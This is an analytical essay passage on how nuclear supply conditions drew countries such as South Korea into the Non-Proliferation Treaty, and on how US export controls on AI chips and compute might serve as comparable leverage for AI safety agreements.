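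Coe and Vaynman (2015) think the treaty needed both bargains and threats. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* argues that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce reluctant states, which was feasible only because most countries complied willingly. Each superpower also needed the other to take part, or it would bear the burden of disciplining its own allies while its rival indulged others. They found support for this in a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it.

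Recording reactions is a better way to look for threats than recording ratifications alone. But the theory explains why superpowers would enforce the treaty, and Canada was not a superpower. O'Mahoney makes this objection to the whole literature, and adds that suppliers became much more willing to make sacrifices for non-proliferation after India's test, while most models treat that willingness as constant. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of scholarly reviews, the historian Leopoldo Nuti complained that the theory takes too little account of the rest of the Cold War. In his view, the superpowers cooperated because they had reached nuclear parity and wanted to stabilise Europe, and they put larger strategic aims ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted.

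### Did members get more nuclear trade?

In a statistical study of civil nuclear cooperation, Fuhrmann (2009) found no evidence that suppliers reward treaty members with more reactors and fuel than outsiders. On average, membership either made no difference to whether a country received nuclear technology or made it less likely to sign a cooperation agreement. His earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, also found no significant support for the idea that new suppliers behave differently from established ones.

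O'Mahoney replied with archival evidence that Italy, Japan and South Korea were all told, more or less plainly, that their supplies might depend on ratifying the treaty. All three ratified, so no supplier had to carry out its threat. He suggests that Fuhrmann's data may show no effect because the countries for which membership would have made a difference were also the most afraid of losing supply, and they joined before they lost any.

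An invented example shows how this can happen. Forty countries want to buy reactors, and twenty of them belonged to the treaty from the start. Suppliers threaten ten of the other twenty and leave the remaining ten alone.

| Buyers | Number | Join under threat | Get a reactor | Would get one outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early members, never threatened | 20 | – | 14 | 14 |
| Outsiders under threat | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
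| Outsiders left alone | 10 | – | 8 | 8 |

Ten buyers got their reactors only because they joined the treaty, but a researcher with only the sales records cannot see this. In those records, 24 of 30 members and 8 of 10 non-members got a reactor, which is 80 per cent of each group, so membership seems to make no difference.

The sales records change if some of the threatened buyers refuse:

| What the ten threatened buyers do | Members with a reactor | Outsiders with a reactor |
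|---|---|---|
| All join | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Seven join, three refuse and go without | 21 of 27 (78%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Seven join, three refuse and buy elsewhere | 21 of 27 (78%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| All refuse and go without | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The link between treaty membership and nuclear supply looks strongest when the threat to withhold supply has persuaded no country to join. It vanishes if every country joins, because there are no non-members left for comparison. If countries that refuse to join find another seller, non-members even seem to get supplies more easily than members. India did roughly this with French fuel, and so did Argentina with its West German reactor. Enough such cases could produce the negative result that Fuhrmann found for cooperation agreements.

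None of this proves that the threats worked, because members would also have no advantage if suppliers had never set conditions. The selection argument explains why settling the question requires evidence of the threats themselves rather than sales records. O'Mahoney has such evidence for three countries, but he chose them because they ratified soon after India's test. Fuhrmann's finding is an average over many suppliers and buyers, so it could be near zero even if supply was decisive for a few.

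A better data set would list all the threats, including those that buyers defied, and compare threatened states outside the treaty with similar states that were not threatened. Even this comparison would tend to overstate the suppliers' influence. American officials picked Italy and Japan because both were already close to ratifying. If six of the ten threatened buyers in the example would have joined within a couple of years anyway, the threat brought in four and made the other six join sooner.

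### Are members less likely to seek a bomb?

Jo and Gartzke (2007) studied which countries start nuclear weapons programmes and which go on to acquire weapons. According to Verdier, they found that members of the treaty were less likely to develop weapons, but that the total number of members did not affect any country's likelihood of doing so. They therefore doubted that the treaty had changed how states behave in general. Verdier thought they had dismissed this possibility too quickly, because they treated superpower guarantees as separate from the treaty when the guarantees helped hold it together.

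Other results vary. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) collected 13 statistical studies and found that membership was associated with less proliferation in six of them, while the other seven had mixed or statistically insignificant results. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why the studies disagree. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers have to guess when they began and ended, and there have been so few programmes that reclassifying a handful can change the result.

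More data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that countries choose whether to join. A government that never wanted a bomb has good reason to sign. Another may want one but sign under pressure, and then find that inspections hinder its efforts to build it. A third may regret a treaty its predecessor signed. All three appear in the data as members without a bomb, and their own statements would not distinguish them because all three would deny ever having wanted one.

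Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to deal with this by matching. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify, then compared members with non-members that were similar on that and other measures. In a given year, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu give two reasons why membership might have this effect. One is that inspections and shared information make cheating riskier, and the other concerns domestic politics.

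Matching can only account for differences between countries that researchers can measure, and a government that privately wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but warns that this kind of data may be unable to settle the question.

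The estimate is also an average over all members, most of which joined without a threat, whereas a supplier wants to know about the reluctant ones. South Korea is the clearest case of a country that a supply condition pushed into the treaty, and it kept its weapons programme for at least nine months after ratifying. It gave up its reprocessing plant only when the United States and Canada threatened it again. The contract model would predict this behaviour from a member that joined under threat. Italy and Japan behaved differently, but neither was trying to build a bomb when it ratified.

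A government that joins and then cheats may also make other members more likely to cheat. Kaplow (2014) argues that states comply with an agreement partly because they expect others to, so a poor record of compliance should lead to more violations. He tested this on violations of the nuclear non-proliferation regime and found strong support. If he is right, a count of new members overstates what a supplier achieves by pressing unwilling governments to sign.

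### Sanctions that are never imposed

The selection problem also affects research on sanctions. Miller argued in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that states which depend heavily on the United States do not start weapons programmes because they expect to be punished. States that do start one tend to be less dependent, so Washington imposes sanctions on the countries least likely to respond, which makes sanctions look ineffective.

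This fits the refusals of India and South Africa, which had their own uranium and had plants closed to inspectors. It is harder to show that dependence restrained the others, because the countries most dependent on American trade and fuel were often also under American protection. Bell and his co-authors (2023) attribute the success of American policy to military, economic and civil nuclear power together, and to a domestic consensus that made American commitments believable for decades. That may well be correct, but it does not establish how much the reactors and fuel contributed.

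Taiwan does not fit Miller's claim well. Few countries depended more on the United States, and in 1978 American officials had explicitly threatened its nuclear export licences. Yet in the 1980s Taiwan was secretly building a plutonium plant. One exception does not refute a claim about what dependent states usually do, but it does suggest that dependence deters a government only if that government expects to be found out.

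### What changes when Canada gets the credit

Much of this literature cites South Korea's ratification as evidence of American power. O'Mahoney lists Drezner, Miller, Way and Sasikumar, Verdier and several others as crediting the United States. But Park had decided to ratify because of Canada's reactor sale, before Congress took up the American loan. How much this affects each study's findings depends on how its author used the case.

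The correction does not change Verdier's estimates, because his regressions contain no variable for threats. They include South Korea as one of 157 countries, with a date of ratification, a defence guarantee and a dangerous neighbour. His text does mention American pressure on Seoul, but that passage is about the French reprocessing plant, where the pressure was real. The correction does not affect Fuhrmann and Lupu's result either, because they study what members do after joining, not who made them join.

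The South Korean case weakens Drezner's argument more. Parliament did vote soon after the threat in Congress, as he wrote, but the vote only carried out a decision that Park had already made. Miller also described a "veiled threat" followed by ratification, and that example fails for the same reason. However, Miller's main argument is about starting weapons programmes, and the later American campaign against the reprocessing plant still supports it.

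The correction most weakens the idea that only superpowers could make countries join the treaty. Canada had no nuclear weapons and gave South Korea no military protection. Its leverage came from a reactor and a loan that the South Korean government wanted. The case is now stronger evidence that supply conditions can bring a country into the treaty than it was when scholars credited Washington, because the threat of losing American troops is no longer an easy alternative explanation.

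Without South Korea, the American record looks a little worse. If a researcher had counted ten American threats over ratification and four successes, removing South Korea would leave three successes in nine and lower the success rate from 40 to 33 per cent. With so few cases, misreading the chronology of just one can change the result this much.

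## Conditions on AI chips and compute

Canada brought South Korea into the Non-Proliferation Treaty by withholding a reactor. By late 2026 the United States was withholding the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, which far more countries wanted. It attaches conditions to their sale, mostly about security, investment and alignment with Washington. None of the conditions now in force requires a buyer to follow AI safety rules or join a treaty, but several proposals since 2023 would add such a requirement.

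Most of the processing power used for AI, called compute, comes from graphics processors (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. A country or company can buy these chips or rent time on them in someone else's data centre, and its access is much easier to cut off if it rents.

### Who needs an American licence

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses chip exports. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced GPUs to about 45 countries, whoever the buyer is. They also need one to supply any company based in China or another embargoed country, wherever the company operates.

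Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid these rules by renting computing capacity abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that put rented capacity abroad at up to a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the capacity inside China doubled during 2027, rented capacity would have to triple for its share to rise from a quarter to a third.

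Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that puts the threshold at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting the work between linked sites. Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are, and if the operator will not tell them, BIS will presume that the exporters knew they needed a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also covers a customer from a non-embargoed country who trains models for a Chinese company.

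The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies operating there are exempt if they report their shipments every month. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how far its government helps to enforce American controls. The Commerce Department has also said it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Like the nuclear conditions, this approach puts pressure on governments, but only to help keep chips away from China.

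The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. An operator who expects a court to strike the rule down has less reason to give up Chinese customers.

### The tiered rule of January 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a general bargain with buyers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, said it gave access to destinations and companies willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations". According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it put 18 countries in a top tier and set national limits for others.

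According to the White House, the rule generally allowed a country in the middle tier to import about 50,000 advanced GPUs. The country could double that limit by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. Companies could get larger allocations by meeting security standards at their data centres.

"Safety" in this rule mainly meant protecting chips and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft and diversion. A government could qualify for the higher limit without regulating how anyone in its territory built AI. Even so, the rule was structured like a nuclear supply condition, with a published demand and reward that were the same for more than a hundred countries.

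Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. Governments therefore never had to decide whether another 50,000 chips were worth an agreement, so the episode provides little evidence of how strong this leverage would have been.

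### Terms for the Gulf and for China

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated its own terms. G42, the country's leading AI company, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, BIS approved chip exports to the Emirati government and certain companies under a framework signed in May 2025, after the country reaffirmed a commitment to match the chips with investment in American AI infrastructure.

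Since 10 July 2026, Emirati government agencies and approved companies have been able to import advanced chips without a licence. The reasons given in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) include a military partnership, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and the UAE's export controls. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists eight approved American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and two approved Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their approval.

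Saudi Arabia has faced similar demands. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in 2009 to get American nuclear cooperation, but the chip conditions place no comparable limit on the kind of AI the country may build.

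China's terms are stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way in January to sales of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, and others of similar power. BIS would judge each application separately, and the exporter had to show that:

- its total shipments of the product to China would be no more than half of what it had shipped to customers in the United States;
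- the sale would not delay any American order;
- an independent American laboratory would test the chips before export;
- the Chinese customer would screen its own users and keep out unauthorised ones.

If American customers had received a million of these chips, China could have had 500,000, or a third of the two countries' total. These conditions protect American buyers and the American lead. They apply to companies and require nothing of the Chinese government.

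Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months. China could not get those chips by promising to behave differently, so for China the bill would be a ban rather than a condition of supply.

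### The export programme and chip tracking

The Trump administration restricts some sales but is promoting others. In August 2026 the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies for its American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI). Each group offers foreign buyers a package of hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

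The selected groups get government help with marketing and, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, priority in export reviews. Officials check the packages against American security and foreign policy interests, but the published terms do not require the buyer's government to adopt any AI rules. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, wanted the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. A supplier could attach safety conditions here, since the government already offers buyers something extra.

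No general law yet requires exporters to verify where their chips end up, but the Chip Security Act would. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed the bill. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee approved in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, such as a signal from the chip or a "periodic" inspection. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that inspections at predictable times would let a smuggler move chips before the inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits partly for this reason.

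The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The law does not yet require sellers to impose a verification condition, but Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits.

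### Three proposals that demand more

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose governments properly regulated the AI developers in their territory. Each government would still license companies itself. Certified countries would then put trade pressure on the rest. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and other specialised inputs to those countries.

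Certification could require applying these trade rules. This would address the problem of buyers turning to less strict suppliers, as Argentina did when it bought from West Germany what Canada would sell only with full-scope safeguards. A chip exporter that sold to an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate, and therefore its access to chips and markets. But the rule would have little effect on an exporter that never wanted a certificate.

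The import ban looks harder to apply than the export ban. A customs officer can recognise a GPU but can't tell whether a company designed a car door with help from an uncertified AI model. If most manufacturers use AI for something, a strict ban becomes a general trade embargo, and a narrow one leaves out most of the economy. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a government could try to exempt a data centre by calling it military.

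O'Keefe (2024) took his title, *Chips for Peace*, from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. He proposed that the United States and its allies, which together dominate the chip supply chain, make three commitments. They would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and stop countries outside the arrangement from undermining the first two. Export controls on chips and cloud computing would be among the tools.

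Sharing benefits gives outsiders a reason to join besides fear of losing supply, but it is also the part of an agreement most likely to disappoint them. NPT members complained that suppliers decided how much nuclear technology to share. An AI agreement would be more convincing if it promised a stated amount of computing time or access to particular models. O'Keefe's coalition would also begin without China, which would have reason to see the coalition as an attempt to hold China back.

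A more restrictive draft came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that thinks superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards such systems. Members would limit the computing power used to train AI and keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility, but they would keep using existing AI systems. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips, and members could take stronger measures against any that continued dangerous development.

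That threshold is nearly fifty times lower than the 750 chips in the American remote-access rule, so inspectors would have to watch many more sites. The draft would also require far more of its strongest members than the NPT, which let five countries keep their weapons. Both leading AI powers would have to stop the work in which they are competing. The draft concedes that the political will does not yet exist. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The United States is the main supplier, and at that time it did not want the kind of agreement that these proposals would make a condition of its supply.

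### Few suppliers and weak substitutes

The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of reactors was in the 1970s. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print their finest features. American export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. France could block a common nuclear rule in the 1970s by refusing to join it, whereas the United States can impose a condition on most of the chip trade by itself, though it depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands to tolerate it.

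China is the only serious alternative supplier, and it cannot yet make enough chips for itself. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations study, projected that Huawei would produce only about 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. These are projections from 2025, and actual output could differ a good deal.

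Huawei is competing for customers in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI*. The United States has tried to make its own chips more attractive and Huawei's less attractive. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export rules. If foreign companies take that warning seriously, Washington gains leverage without selling any more chips.

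Buyers may also need less compute than sellers assume. A country that wants AI for its hospitals or tax offices can run a freely downloadable Chinese model on a modest number of chips. It needs a very large cluster only if it wants to train a leading model itself. Nuclear power had no real equivalent to these free models, because a reactor can't be copied like software.

### Three years after a cut-off

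Suppose a country has a light-water reactor, a data centre with its own chips, and a rented cluster abroad. Each provides 100 units of service a year. On 1 January the suppliers stop all deliveries and services, and the country finds no substitute. The example makes these assumptions:

- The reactor has just refuelled and needs a new batch of fuel every January. The operator has one batch in store. When that is used up, the reactor can run for three more months at 80 per cent power.
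- A tenth of the working chips fail each year. If deliveries had continued, the country would have doubled its capacity every year, to 200 units in the second year and 400 in the third.
- The owner of the rented cluster gives one month's notice.

| Average service during the year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Owned chips | 95 | 86 | 77 |
| Owned chips, as a share of planned capacity | 95% | 43% | 19% |
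| Rented compute | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The reactor's owner has two years to negotiate or find another seller before facing a shutdown, while the renter has a month. The owner of the chips still has more than three-quarters of its original capacity in the third year, so the cut-off would hardly affect it if it only wanted to keep existing services running. If better software also halved the computing needed for a given task each year, those chips could do about three times as much of that task in the third year as before the cut-off.

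A country trying to keep up with the leading AI developers would fare much worse, with less than a fifth of its planned computing power by the third year. A supplier of chips that the country owns can therefore threaten its ambitions more easily than its existing services. This threat depends on new generations of chips continuing to be much better than old ones. South Africa could run Koeberg for years on a few loads of fuel, whereas an AI developer's stockpiled chips would quickly fall behind newer ones.

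Rented compute gives the strongest leverage, but only to whoever controls the data centre. Washington cannot switch off a cluster that a Malaysian company owns, but it can threaten that company's future chip supply, as the November rule does. Operators that already provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on later exports. The threat is weaker against an operator that plans no further purchases. Tenants also prepare for cut-offs. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity overseas before the rule arrived.

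Chips that stopped working without a renewed licence would give a supplier similar leverage over their owners. The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diversion, which is a much weaker power. Buyers would have good reason to resist chips that could be disabled remotely, because the supplier could later use that power to enforce conditions they had never accepted.

### Counting chips and checking their use

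An inspector can find a large AI data centre fairly easily, because it uses a lot of electricity and needs cooling. Smaller clusters are harder to find. The 750 H100 chips in the American threshold would fit into about 94 standard eight-chip servers and use roughly a megawatt, which many ordinary buildings can supply. Chips also have no radioactive signature. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would help inspectors compare the two.

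An inspector who located the chips would still not know what they were being used for. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much plutonium a site holds, and a missing kilogram matters much the same at any site. But the same GPU can recommend films and train a dangerous model on the same day. The November rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, but companies claim the exemption by filing a report with BIS. Enforcing AI safety rules would require evidence of what the chips were computing, and operators would worry about exposing their customers' data and their own models. Japanese companies similarly feared that nuclear inspections would expose their industrial secrets.

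Item safeguards and full-scope safeguards have rough counterparts in controls on AI chips. Tracking Nvidia's exported chips is like inspecting a purchased reactor, since it leaves out anything the country makes or smuggles. A full-scope rule would cover all large computing sites, including military sites and those with Chinese chips. No American rule in force requires that.

### No treaty to join, and a rival to persuade

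In 1975 a supplier could tell a reluctant customer to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which already had more than 80 members. No comparable treaty exists for AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not limit computing power or provide for inspectors.

A supplier could still write its own safety conditions, such as independent tests of powerful models or a duty to report serious incidents. The American law of 1978 similarly required full-scope safeguards but not treaty membership. But a buyer would then depend on the supplier both for chips and for a judgement on whether the buyer had complied. Euratom resisted American demands in 1978 partly because it did not know how Washington would use its veto over reprocessing. A treaty with its own inspectors would make the conditions look less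 like an order from a competitor and make it harder for one government to change them.

The biggest difference between using chips and reactors as leverage may be which country is reluctant. Italy, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all relied on the United States for protection. The Gulf states are in a similar position today, and a safety condition might work on them, especially since they have already accepted demands over security and investment. China is a military rival of the United States and builds some of the world's most capable AI models. It would gain little from American goodwill and would suspect that a safety condition was meant to keep it behind.

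China has also shown that it may turn down supply. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The government apparently valued its own chip industry more than the immediate computing power, though Chinese companies kept renting better chips abroad. India made a similar choice when it accepted less electricity from Tarapur to keep its other nuclear plants closed to inspectors.

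The Soviet Union and the United States promoted the NPT together because it let both keep their nuclear weapons and they wanted few other countries to have any. In AI, the two leading powers, the United States and China, are the main source of the risks that most safety proposals address. A condition on chip supplies to Malaysia or Brazil could stop developers from moving there to avoid regulation, but it would not make an American or Chinese laboratory test its models.

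### Smuggling, Chinese factories and better software

A smuggler can hide a chip far more easily than a reactor, and the chip keeps working for years without the new fuel a reactor needs every year or so. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for more than 180 clusters at the American threshold. Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping divert chips to China, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's products over two years but denies diverting any.

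Smuggling reduces leverage but doesn't eliminate it, because smuggled chips usually cost more, come without the maker's support, and are hard to assemble openly into the largest clusters. Tracking would add to these disadvantages, and the US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments. But a safety condition might also give more buyers a motive to smuggle. For example, a government that is now free to keep its models secret might look for untracked chips if tracked ones came with inspectors.

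Critics of export controls also argue that they encourage buyers to do without American chips. Nvidia lobbied against the remote-access rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States. Argentina said it secretly built an enrichment plant because the United States had cut off its nuclear fuel. Most countries could not respond to chip controls by making their own chips, because a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs equipment from several countries. China has been trying to do so since before the strictest controls. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, though it is not allowed to sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. The Match Act, the third measure in the defence bill, would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China.

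The controls have probably both slowed Chinese AI companies and made China more determined to make its own chips. China wanted its own chip industry anyway, so selling freely would not necessarily have prevented that. For a supplier considering a safety condition, how long China would remain behind matters more. If the condition takes ten years to negotiate, China's own chips may be much better by then.

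Better software could weaken chip conditions sooner. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, three years from now 750 chips could do work that would take about 17,000 today. The estimates ranged from five to fourteen months, and at the slowest rate 750 chips could do the work of about 4,500. A fixed threshold would miss more and more dangerous work, so regulators would have to keep lowering it and inspecting smaller sites.

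Leading developers also benefit from better software, so efficiency gains do not necessarily help smaller ones catch up. This is reassuring if the aim is to preserve a lead, but less so if the aim is to stop anyone from building a model above a fixed level of danger, because the compute needed to reach that level halves about every eight months whatever the leaders do. Uranium enrichment also became easier over time, but the amount of material needed for a bomb did not fall at that rate.

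### Resentment of a two-class system

Brazil stayed out of the NPT until 1998 largely because it resented the treaty's two classes of member. The tiered chip rule drew similar complaints within days. It left several European countries, including the NATO allies Poland and Portugal, out of the top tier, and the European Commission objected that it treated members of the same single market differently.

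The November 2026 rule dropped the tiers but kept some of the inequality. In Singapore or Brazil, an American company can import chips without a licence if it files reports, while a local company building the same data centre must apply for one. Holland & Knight notes that chip designers in Israel, a close American partner, cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. The Emirates' best-known AI company may have to become American to keep its privileges. These distinctions depend on nationality and trust, so a country cannot remove them by adopting better safety rules.

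A safety condition could be fairer if every country that met the same published standard got the same access. This is one advantage of certifying countries, as Trager and colleagues propose, over making separate deals. Buyers would still ask whether the supplier met the standard itself. Japan and West Germany made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections, and the United States responded by accepting inspectors at some of its own civilian plants. American AI companies could submit to the same tests and site visits that Washington demanded abroad. They would give up some secrecy, but other governments would have less reason to call the standard a pretext.

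Even under equal rules, some countries would have less power than others. A poor country that met every standard might still be unable to afford the chips, yet it would be accepting limits on a technology it did not have. O'Keefe's promise of shared benefits is meant for such countries. If the members failed to keep it, those countries would have given up the option of building powerful AI themselves and received little in return. Some NPT members felt much the same way about their own situation when the nuclear suppliers exempted India in 2008.
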